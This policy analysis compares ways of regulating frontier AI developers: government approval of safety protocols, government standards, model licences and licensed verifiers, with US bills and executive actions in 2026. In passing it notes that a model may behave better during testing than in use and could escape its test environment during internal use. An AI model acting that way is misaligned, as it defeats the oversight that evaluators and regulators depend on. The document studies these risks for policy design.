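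The regulator might still approve a vague protocol, either to avoid a dispute or because it doesn't know what to ask for. Precision also has drawbacks. *From Principles to Rules* warns that specific rules can go out of date quickly and encourage companies to treat compliance as box-ticking.

A protocol can limit those drawbacks by being precise about triggers and decisions while leaving the methods open. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would require developers to define their thresholds by model behaviour or test results, explain why their tests are sufficient, and state when they would stop development or deployment. Ayobami suggests defining each risk level through example tasks. For instance, a model would reach the third of four levels of autonomy if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Similarly,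 A can promise four weeks of attacks by outside experts without listing the attacks in advance.

### Raising the weakest protocols

According to Stelling and colleagues, a company that adopted every leading practice already in use at a peer would score 54 percent. That is three times the median score, so most developers could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills expects government supervisors to spread good practices from one company to the next. If company A's protocol included four weeks of testing, a regulator that had read it could ask company B why it doesn't do the same, and B could hardly answer that it's impossible.

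Outside researchers can already make such comparisons, as the scores show. A regulator could also read the redacted passages and reject a weak protocol. But it might not be allowed to tell developer B how developer A's best test works, because the method could be a trade secret.

A successful regulator could also discourage developers from improving their safeguards. Under ARI's blueprint, a developer that demonstrates a stronger safeguard can prompt the government to require it of every developer. The developer might welcome that, since its competitors would bear the same cost. But it might not disclose an expensive safeguard if it wants to be free to drop it later.

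If every developer copies A's test, they will all miss whatever that test misses. The regulator could reduce this risk by asking B for protection at least as good as A's without requiring the same method. American mine operators could similarly replace a federal standard with an equally safe alternative.

### Judgment before irreversible harm

*Frontier AI Regulation* distinguishes enforcement by a supervisor, which penalises companies after they break the rules, from licensing, which is preventive. A penalty can't undo a catastrophe, and it deters less when the damage would exceed what the company can pay.

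A developer cannot recall published weights or take back instructions that a model has already given to a terrorist. *Frontier AI Regulation* adds that thieves can steal a model before its release and that developers use models internally first. A rule that applied only to public release could therefore come too late.

Critics can also accept that irreversible harm calls for prior judgment but argue that the regulator should judge the model rather than the protocol. B's protocol might be a year older than the model it governs, and the regulator might have approved it without imagining what that model could do. Defenders can answer that approval sets the standard a model must meet before anyone knows which model will fail, and while executives aren't facing a competitor's release the following week. That is an advantage, but it only partly answers the objection. For a step such as publishing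 weights, the regulator should also want a safety case for the particular model, which brings approval close to licensing.

### How approval could work, step by step

An approval law would first have to ban certain activities unless the developer has an accepted protocol. These could include training frontier models, using them extensively inside the company, or releasing them. Wills similarly proposes banning activities such as training above a compute threshold unless the developer submits to supervision. Existing developers would need a transition period, or they would all have to shut down the day the law took effect.

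B then submits its full, unredacted protocol and the evidence behind it. For the two-day test, this means results from earlier models and an explanation of why two days is enough. B names an officer responsible for the protocol, as ARI would require, and publishes a redacted version so outsiders can comment.

Within a few days, an official checks that the submission is complete. It has to cover every subject in the statute, name the tests and thresholds, and identify who can stop a release. The official returns an incomplete submission without judging its quality. The period for a decision starts only when the submission is complete, so a developer can't use up the review time with a half-finished draft.

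Specialists next assess the protocol against criteria in the statute. They compare it with other developers' protocols, rerun a sample of the tests and consult independent experts on subjects they don't know well. They also send B written questions, and the review period pauses until B replies. A good question would be how many serious weaknesses B's testers found on the second day. If the testers were still finding new ones when the test ended, two days was too short.

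The regulator can accept the protocol, accept it with conditions or refuse it, and gives written reasons. It might accept B's protocol on condition that outside experts spend four weeks testing any model that crosses the biological-risk threshold. Conditions save time when only one or two clauses are weak. If the protocol needs twenty conditions, the regulator would do better to refuse it, because adding that many amounts to writing the protocol for the developer.

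Once the regulator accepts a developer's protocol, the developer must follow its text and any conditions the regulator attached, and skipping a week of the testing it promised is an offence. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that the developer will comply, so inspectors or auditors still have to check.

B will soon want to change its protocol. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "material modification" as a significant change to a protocol, including to how the developer assesses, mitigates or manages catastrophic risk, and leaves the detailed criteria to regulations. An approval law could let minor edits take effect when B notifies the regulator, but require B to wait for the regulator's acceptance before making material changes. It should probably let B tighten a safeguard immediately, so that B doesn't have to keep using a test it knows is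 poor while waiting for permission to use a better one.

If B breaks the protocol, or new evidence shows it is inadequate, the regulator can suspend its acceptance. The suspension should cover only the dangerous activities, because B must still monitor misuse and repair the safeguards on models already in use. For emergencies, ARI proposes an order that takes effect immediately and lapses after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend it.

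A developer can appeal against a refusal, a condition or a suspension. A refused protocol should not take effect during the appeal, or developers could get round the regulator by appealing. The tribunal would ask whether the regulator applied the statutory criteria fairly, and would usually defer to its technical judgment.

### How safe is safe enough?

The hardest choice is what the specialists should measure a protocol against. The table applies four possible standards to B's two-day test.

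| Standard | What B would have to show | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care | A careful developer could have chosen a two-day test | How careful developers behave in a field with few settled practices |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Longer testing would cost grossly more than the risk reduction is worth | Which costs count, and how much risk may remain |
| Numerical risk limit | With two days of testing, the total risk stays below the limit | How to estimate the risk |
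| No worse than best practice | No comparable developer has a better test | Whether the best existing test is good enough |

One advantage of reasonable care, the standard in SB 1047, is that courts know it well. But courts usually apply it to a single decision after something has gone wrong. A regulator approving a protocol has to apply it to future decisions, and a developer's engineers can learn little from the phrase "reasonable care" alone about how long to test.

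"As low as reasonably practicable" is a stricter standard from British safety law. In a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk. Suppose four weeks of extra testing would cost B $20 million and halve a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion catastrophe, for an expected saving of $5 million a year. B could skip the testing under a simple comparison of one year's costs and benefits, but a regulator could reasonably decide that a cost four times the benefit is not grossly disproportionate.

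The statute would have to specify whether B may count revenue lost to a faster competitor as a cost. If B may, the revenue lost through delay could make almost any safeguard look disproportionate. The standard also sets no upper limit on the remaining risk. Unless the law added one, B could in principle meet the standard with a very dangerous model if every further precaution were impracticable.

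A numerical limit would solve that problem if anyone could measure the risk. Suppose B expects five serious attempts a year to use its model for a biological attack. Each has a 1-in-100 chance of getting past the safeguards, and each attempt that gets past them has a 1-in-50 chance of causing a catastrophe. The yearly risk is then about 1 in 1,000. Testing can help B estimate the chance of getting past the safeguards, but B would need about 300 realistic and independent attacks, all unsuccessful, to be 95 percent confident that it was below 1 in 100. The number of attempts and the chance that a successful one causes a catastrophe are largely guesses. If both are ten times too low, the yearly risk is about 1 in 10.

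Parliament or Congress would also have to decide whether the limit applied to each developer or to the whole industry. If twelve developers each carried a separate yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, the industry's yearly risk would be about 1 in 80.

Best practice is the easiest standard to apply, because the regulator has the other protocols on file. Under this standard, the regulator would immediately reject B's test if A's were feasible for B. However, Stelling and colleagues calculated that even a developer that matched its best competitor on every point would score only 54 percent on their criteria, which draw on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The standard would also permit two-day testing if all developers cut their testing to that length. ARI would prevent that by forbidding the government to accept lower safety margins than it had set in the previous cycle.

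The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* uses another test, under which a developer's safeguards are adequate if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of both. A model with $200 billion of expected benefits could pass despite a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, because the expected harm is $100 billion. The law would therefore allow more danger from more useful models, and many of the people in danger might receive little of the benefit.

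For now, a regulator should probably treat best practice as the minimum and require developers to go further wherever reasonably practicable. It could add numerical targets for things testers can measure, such as the share of attacks that get past a safeguard. The legislature should still state what level of risk is unacceptable regardless of the cost of reducing it, even if the regulator could apply that limit only in obvious cases.

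### Who has proposed what

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is an early source for many of these ideas, but it does not propose protocol approval. Its 24 contributors, who included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describe three ways to ensure compliance with safety standards: voluntary certification, a supervisory authority that can impose penalties, and licences to deploy and perhaps develop frontier models. Developers, academics and civil society would take part in setting the standards, which would not come from each company's own protocol. According to a footnote, a licence could cover either an activity or a company. Licensing a company only if its protocol was adequate would be very close to protocol approval, but the paper does not develop this idea.

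The contributors thought licensing would be excessive for the models of 2023 but might become justified if models posed severe risks to public safety. They also wanted governments to invest in expertise first, because companies can more easily capture a regulator that knows much less than they do.

*From Principles to Rules* comes closer to recommending approval. It recommends that governments start with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and move towards specific rules as regulators learn. Regulators would judge whether a developer's safety policy was good enough and correct it if necessary. They might require a safety case before each deployment, and some might work permanently in developers' offices. They would supervise developers closely, but developers would not have to wait for a formal decision. The recommendation depends on seven assumptions, including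 that regulators can judge practices better than they can write rules. The paper accepts that more detailed government rules might be preferable if that assumption is wrong. American nuclear regulation started with such rules and later adopted a more principle-based approach.

Wills also proposes supervision, in which officials would read internal documents, interview staff and, if they found serious risks, delay a release or revoke a licence. They would not need to approve a protocol. Wills acknowledges that so much discretion could lead to arbitrary decisions. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes reviews that are further from approval, because they would check only whether a company follows its protocol. A separate kind of review would assess whether the protocol is adequate. Ayobami would have the government set common thresholds and perhaps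 license models before deployment.

Of these proposals, ARI's 2026 blueprint comes closest to protocol approval. Each developer would write and file its own protocol, and federal examiners would judge whether it met the government's minimum standards. Private bodies might eventually help check that developers follow their protocols, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. If a developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, development or deployment would stop until they resolved the dispute. However, the blueprint does not describe a step at which a developer must wait for acceptance before using its protocol. It also has the government write more of the rules than Braithwaite's model did.

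Under the July text of the *FRONTIER Act*, developers would write their own protocols, and a Commerce Department official would set minimum requirements for them. But private organisations licensed by that official would assess whether the protocols are adequate, and only for the very largest developers. Legislators have since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the new version the least prescriptive of three federal bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Another of the three, the MONITOR Act, would create a model licence by requiring approval of each advanced model before release.

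Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. In August, ARI wrote that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". American developers may therefore already need a form of official consent, but without published criteria they can't know in advance what their protocols should contain.

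## The case for government-written standards and licences for models

Some critics think protocol approval is too generous because it lets developers write the first draft of their own rules. They want the government to write the safety standards, license each powerful model, or both. A government can do either without the other. It could publish a standard and let developers certify that they meet it, or it could decide on each model without publishing a standard, which is close to what the Trump administration did in the summer of 2026.

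### The September letter to the Senate

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and nineteen other organisations, including Common Cause, the Future of Life Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to the Senate's leaders on 16 September 2026. They asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent evaluation of advanced models before companies use them internally or release them, and a federal law that would leave states free to add stricter rules.

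Senators were already negotiating a bill five days before the letter, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). They were considering a duty of care for developers and a government power to block unsafe models, though companies could challenge a block in federal court. Their draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and they were still arguing about who should run the tests.

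The signatories argued mostly from the companies' record. They wrote that leading companies had released products that endangered users and had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. Neither legislators nor the public could tell whether companies kept even their own safety commitments. Senator Adam Schiff had drawn a similar lesson three days earlier in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that Congress failed when it left social media companies to regulate themselves.

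The better reason for government to take over the drafting from developers is that the first draft shapes the final text. If a developer proposes two days of testing, officials may bargain it up to a week and count that as a success. If they had written the standard themselves, they might have asked every developer for four weeks, and they would have had that argument once instead of separately with each company's lawyers. Secrecy and broken promises are good reasons for outside checks, but a regulator with access to unredacted protocols and company records could deal with both while developers kept the drafting.

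Developers could still write protocols under the kind of law that the letter demands, as they would under Americans for Responsible Innovation's own blueprint.

### What makes drug approval work

People who want to license AI models often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine what the comparison would require. They define approval regulation as a regime in which a regulator makes a company run tests before taking a further step, such as selling a product, and uses the results to decide whether to allow it.

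The tests and the veto reinforce each other. A drug company tests in the way the regulator wants because it can't sell the drug without the results. The regulator usually demands more evidence than the company would have collected for itself. And because the newest drugs earn the most, even a profitable company will soon need the regulator's approval again, which gives it a reason to behave well in the meantime. This incentive would probably be strong in AI too, since models go out of date quickly.

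Carpenter and Ezell then describe the conditions that let this system work for drugs. The table compares these with conditions in frontier AI, mostly using the evidence Carpenter and Ezell had in 2024.

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| A clear thing to approve | A defined molecule | Doubtful, because fine-tuning or new tools can change a model's risks |
| Known companies | A sponsor files each application | Largely met for the biggest developers, less so for businesses that build on their models |
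| Ways to measure risk | Known harms, such as liver damage, with statistics from trials | Mostly unmet |
| Regulator can see the tests | Trials involve hospitals, funders and outside scientists | Partly met, if developers share their results |
| Regulator can see development | Selling an unapproved drug is hard to hide | Partly met, because large training runs need large data centres |

The most serious gap is in measuring risk. Drug regulators know roughly what can go wrong and can use data on thousands of patients to estimate how often it happens. AI testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the bank stress tests done before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use.

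It is also hard to define what the regulator is approving, because a developer or its customers can modify a model after it has been licensed. A licensing law therefore has to say which changes need a new licence. The regulator would face a constant stream of applications if every update needed one, but a dangerous modification could escape review if only newly trained models did.

Models can also do harm before anyone applies to release them. Thieves could steal the weights of an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug usually sits on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs, or for the data centres that host them. They conclude that a simple copy of the FDA would fit badly, but not that approval of AI models is impossible.

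Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to follow through once it has approved their drugs. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those promises. An AI developer might similarly neglect the monitoring it promised in order to get a licence, unless the regulator was able and willing to suspend the licence.

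The FDA is a better precedent for model licences than for government-written rules. It strongly influences how companies test, but the companies run the trials and compile the evidence.

### The MONITOR Act

In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a licence for AI models that would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met federal safety criteria. The Department of Energy would have run the testing programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

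Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing. This would save the government from hiring a large testing staff, but officials would still need to be able to recognise a poor test report.

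Under this bill, B's two-day test would matter much less, because B would need an outside verifier's results and official approval whatever its protocol allowed. Hashim and colleagues mention no role for the protocol in the approval decision. B would still have to write a protocol for California, since the bill would not override stronger state laws, but approval of B's model would not by itself oblige B to follow it.

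### The practice that MONITOR would formalise

The executive branch already reviews models before release, although no statute requires developers to submit them. These reviews began as voluntary testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic and OpenAI had been partners since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. Developers sometimes gave it versions with weaker safeguards so it could look for national security risks, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews*. Officials could therefore see far more than when Carpenter and Ezell wrote, but only while the companies agreed to testing.

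President Trump made the arrangement more formal on 2 June with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework around a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. Representative Don Beyer, who later sponsored the SAFE AI Act, criticised the order for leaving companies free to release powerful models, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026).

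Officials soon went further than the order suggested. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

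The administration finished its testing framework in August but kept it secret, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the large companies had read the rules while most open-source developers had not. At the end of September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry. The vice president still preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Hashim and colleagues report that by early December the White House's new task force on advanced AI had nevertheless given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors.

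A developer that refused the June request would not have broken the executive order, which made cooperation voluntary. The order also gave companies no rights enforceable in court, so a developer could not rely on it to appeal the government's answer. A licensing statute could publish the criteria, set a deadline for decisions and give a refused developer a hearing. It could also cover biological risks, which the order's cyber threshold leaves out. These are good reasons to prefer a formal licence to an informal one, but they don't show that licensing models is better than approving protocols.

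### The SAFE AI Act

The SAFE AI Act would give government staff more of the work. Two Democrats, Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline in November. A discussion draft followed on 2 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. As Hashim and colleagues describe the draft, the government would set mandatory safety standards for models and place its own evaluators inside AI companies to test each model before internal use or release. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

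An evaluator who works at the company could learn about a failed safeguard test on the day it happened, whereas the inspector in Braithwaite's example visits only once a year. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share the company's views, so the government would probably have to rotate them.

This bill would require companies to have safety frameworks and to report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jacobs complained in the same release that at present "the companies write their own rules". Under the bill they would still write protocols, but government standards would determine whether a model was safe enough. Neither the release nor Hashim and colleagues describe a step at which an official approves the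 protocol itself.

The draft would also let CAISI control the pace of development by requiring developers to specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into developing models. CAISI could also demand a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

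Under the wording that Hashim and colleagues quote, the company would set its own limit on growth and then have to obey it, which makes this part of the bill surprisingly close to enforced self-regulation. A developer could set a limit so high that it never applied, unless CAISI could reject it.

Hashim and colleagues see delay as the main weakness, because most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months. If the bill became law in January 2027, they would start in about July 2028, half a year after Illinois's protocol rules. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but might have no finished standard to judge it by.

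### How defenders of protocol approval reply

Defenders of protocol approval doubt that the government knows enough to write detailed standards. The FDA's testing standards developed alongside pharmacology and cancer research, and no comparable body of knowledge about frontier models exists yet. The government could build that expertise. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed strengthening CAISI as the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). A regulator that approves protocols would need expertise too, but it could learn from what developers propose in the twelve protocols it reads, while a regulator writing a standard from scratch would have to devise every test itself.

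They also argue that standards become outdated. A supporter of the FRONTIER Act, the third federal bill, warned in a statement on Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". This is a good objection to putting technical tests in a statute, but it is weaker against the SAFE AI Act if the agency can revise its standards without going back to Congress. Jacobs says the bill would adapt as the technology changes. Even so, changing a test in one developer's approved protocol would probably be quicker than changing a rule for everyone.

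A licence for release also doesn't cover how the company uses a model internally before release. A developer could use an unreleased model for months to write code or run experiments, and the model could escape its test environment in that time. A protocol can cover training, security and internal use, as California already requires. This objection is serious for the MONITOR Act if approval applies only to release. It mostly fails against the SAFE AI Act and the September letter, which both call for evaluation before internal use. Still, an evaluation describes a model at one moment, and the developer also needs rules for monitoring it afterwards and deciding who can shut it down.

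Carpenter and Ezell's analysis suggests a further reply, which is that the regulator doesn't have to decide whether each modified model is a new product, because a protocol governs the company's conduct. The protocol can specify which changes require new tests. However, protocol approval doesn't make risk any easier to measure, and none of these replies answers the worry that a company's first draft will shape the final rule.

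### Combining standards, protocols and licences

The two views are compatible if the government sets the minimum requirements. It would decide how much risk is acceptable and prescribe a few essential tests. Each developer would write a protocol explaining how it would meet these requirements, and a regulator would approve or refuse it. Only models above a danger threshold would also need a licence. Drug companies already face two decisions of this kind, since a drug needs official investigational status while they study it and separate approval before they sell it.

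Suppose the government required outside experts to spend four weeks attacking any model that crosses the biological-risk threshold. B would specify in its protocol who the experts are, how much access they get and who can stop the release. The regulator could refuse the protocol if B gave the experts too little access to find anything. B could propose a different test if it showed that the test protected people at least as well. When a model crossed the threshold, B would submit the results and wait for a licence. B's models below the threshold would need only the approved protocol.

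Congress could come close to this design by adding approval of protocols to the SAFE AI Act, and could use that step to shorten the 18-month wait. Large developers already publish protocols in California, so the regulator could begin reviewing those at once and write its standards as it learned which tests worked. The risk is that the first approved protocols would become the template for the national standard, which companies would then have written themselves.

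## Designs between publication and approval

Congress could also give an outsider a say over a developer's protocol without making the developer wait for official approval. In 2026, two members of Congress, a law student and Anthropic drafted ways to do this. Their designs, and several older ones, differ mostly in what happens when an outsider thinks developer B's two-day test is too short and B disagrees.

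### A power to object or order corrections

If a regulator can only object, B can use its two-day test until an official orders a change. This lets officials concentrate on the clauses that worry them.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. FINRA can apply a minor rule change as soon as it publishes the text, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it, according to *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026).

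Sixty days is a reasonable wait for a small change to a record-keeping rule, but waiting is riskier with B's clause. If B shortens its test on Monday and releases a model on Friday, an order from the regulator six weeks later may come too late. The regulator also has to show why the clause is inadequate, whereas under an approval system the developer has to show why it is good enough. An agency short of staff may object to very little, and outsiders can easily mistake its lack of objections for satisfaction.

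The European Union comes close to this design. A developer that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI must send its protocol to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but can use it without the Office's approval. Following the code is one recognised way to show compliance with the AI Act. If the Office doubts that B is complying, it can demand documents and run its own evaluation of the model. The Commission can then require B to meet its duties, to add safeguards if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Because these powers enforce the Act and not the protocol, the Office would have to argue that two days of testing does not meet B's duty to assess and reduce systemic risks.

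### Approval by default

A law can also treat a regulator's silence as consent. A developer submits its protocol, which takes effect after, say, 30 days unless the regulator refuses it. American drug trials work this way. A company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold.

The regulator can read the protocol before anyone relies on it, and the developer knows the latest date by which it will get an answer. An overworked agency can't hold up a release simply by failing to review the protocol.

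If 30 days of silence counts as approval, an agency may approve protocols it has never read. A developer that produced a new version every five weeks, as Anthropic did in early 2026, would have a draft pending for 30 of every 35 days. With twelve developers working at that pace, the regulator would have about ten drafts to read at any time. Once the 30 days had passed, a developer could tell customers and courts that its protocol had official approval. A statute could limit the damage by stating that silence is not evidence that a protocol is adequate and by requiring an explicit decision on important changes.

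### Licensed verifiers and the Great American AI Act

Independent verification organisations have the most influence where the government licenses them to judge a developer's protocol as well as whether the developer follows it. A June 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have let private auditors veto a model's release, but the final text, like most later proposals, required them only to report.

In Illinois, a developer will choose and pay its own auditor. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026), a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble, with only the uncertain threat of a lawsuit to deter companies from hiring an auditor that approves everything. Bullock argues that the licence matters because officials who license auditors can write rules on conflicts of interest and remove auditors who break them. Virginia's legislators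 considered licensing auditors in 2026 but settled for a study, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed federal licensing in June 2026 in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have moved CAISI out of the government's standards institute, authorised $100 million a year for it and made it the regulator. Every large developer would have had to hire a licensed organisation within a year, and again every six months, to check whether it was complying and whether its safeguards were adequate.

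In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock thought the federal rules were the best yet proposed, but that the draft as written would do more harm than good, because courts could read that phrase to cover many more state laws than the three on frontier safety.

Bullock also found a gap in the enforcement rules. CAISI could penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the auditor's recommendations. CAISI might have filled the gap by regulation, though Bullock warned that courts had become sceptical of agencies that read their powers so broadly.

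### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier safety part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as H.R. 9925, pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives divides developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

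| Tier | Money threshold over the previous three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a protocol; hire an auditor every year to check adherence; register |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed organisation to assess whether the protocol and safeguards are adequate |

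Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for protocols and license the verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the post. The bill also appropriates no money for the office, although developers' registration fees would pay for the register.

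To get a licence, an organisation would have to submit a plan covering its tests, its methods and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan was adequate and that the applicant was independent of the AI industry. The organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be poorly safeguarded, unless it had reported the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to make. This exception would give organisations a reason to report problems in writing.

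The licence would have to be the main safeguard keeping verifiers honest. The bill would make licensed organisations immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, except where wilful misconduct led to death or serious injury. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the job. But immunity would largely remove the threat of a lawsuit, which Bullock saw as the only restraint on rubber-stamping under the Illinois law. The top tier would also contain only a handful of companies, so losing one client could cost a verifier much of its income.

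### What happens when B ignores its verifier

Suppose B is in the top tier and its verifier concludes that two days of testing is too short. The verifier recommends four weeks of attacks by outside experts and sends its report to B and the Under Secretary at the same time. B has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about the recommendation. The verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether B's response is adequate. Within 30 days of getting the report, B must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes the opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report.

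If B replies that it will keep the two-day test, the procedure largely ends. B could pay up to $1 million a day for denying the verifier access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the findings, but rejecting a recommendation is not a listed violation.

The Under Secretary could order another assessment and might be able to go further by regulation. The bill requires the office to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license", but the phrase appears in a list about licensing verifiers, so it may not apply to developers. It is also unclear whether developers must meet the Under Secretary's minimum requirements for protocols. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says that protocols must conform to them. However, the section that creates the duty to have a protocol, and the penalty for breaking that duty, lists nine subjects of its own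 and does not mention those requirements, so B could argue that they are not binding.

The Commerce Secretary would have a much stronger power, but only in emergencies. The Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release on finding that it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the danger continued. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful offenders could go to prison for up to ten years.

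B's two-day test is a reason to worry, but by itself it is hardly an impending catastrophe. The July bill therefore offers little between a recommendation that B may ignore and an emergency order that officials could seldom justify. A power to order corrections would fill that gap. Congress could add this power with one sentence making it a violation to reject a verifier's recommendation unless the Under Secretary agreed that B's alternative was as good.

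### The June order against Anthropic

The emergency procedure would also have limited the government. According to Bullock, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. Bullock criticised the improvised legal basis and the lack of due process for the company, whether or not the danger was real.

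Under the July bill, any federal official, including the president, who wanted to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk would have had to use the new procedure. The government could issue a provisional order before defending it, but the developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of the order, and the Secretary would have had to show adequate evidence. A court could normally review an order only once it was final, and could overturn it only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

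### State laws under the July bill

The July bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The ban is narrower than the one in the June draft, but it has no time limit. The auditing area also covers any requirement that a developer obtain "approval" before training or releasing a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. States would therefore lose the power to approve safety protocols, and the bill would not create a federal approval process to replace it.

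The timing was also awkward, because the bill sets no delay before it overrides the state laws, but developers would have had at least a year before they needed a federal protocol. The duty to hire a verifier would have started no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one that could take on a client. If the bill had become law in January 2027 and officials had used the full 180 days to write their licensing rules, verification could hardly have become compulsory before the middle of 2028.

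The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) called the bill the strongest federal proposal to date but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the bill's override of state laws and to its lack of a channel for whistleblowers to report violations. Such a channel is important for outside verification because a verifier can miss what employees know.

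### Trahan's November revision

Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November and promised the full text in the coming days, according to Targeted News Service. The biggest change is that stronger state laws would remain in force, as Hashim and colleagues describe the revision. B would therefore still have to publish a protocol under California law and undergo a yearly audit under Illinois law. Obernolte, who has long wanted federal law to override state AI laws, is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The bill may well have lost its Republican support over the change on state laws.

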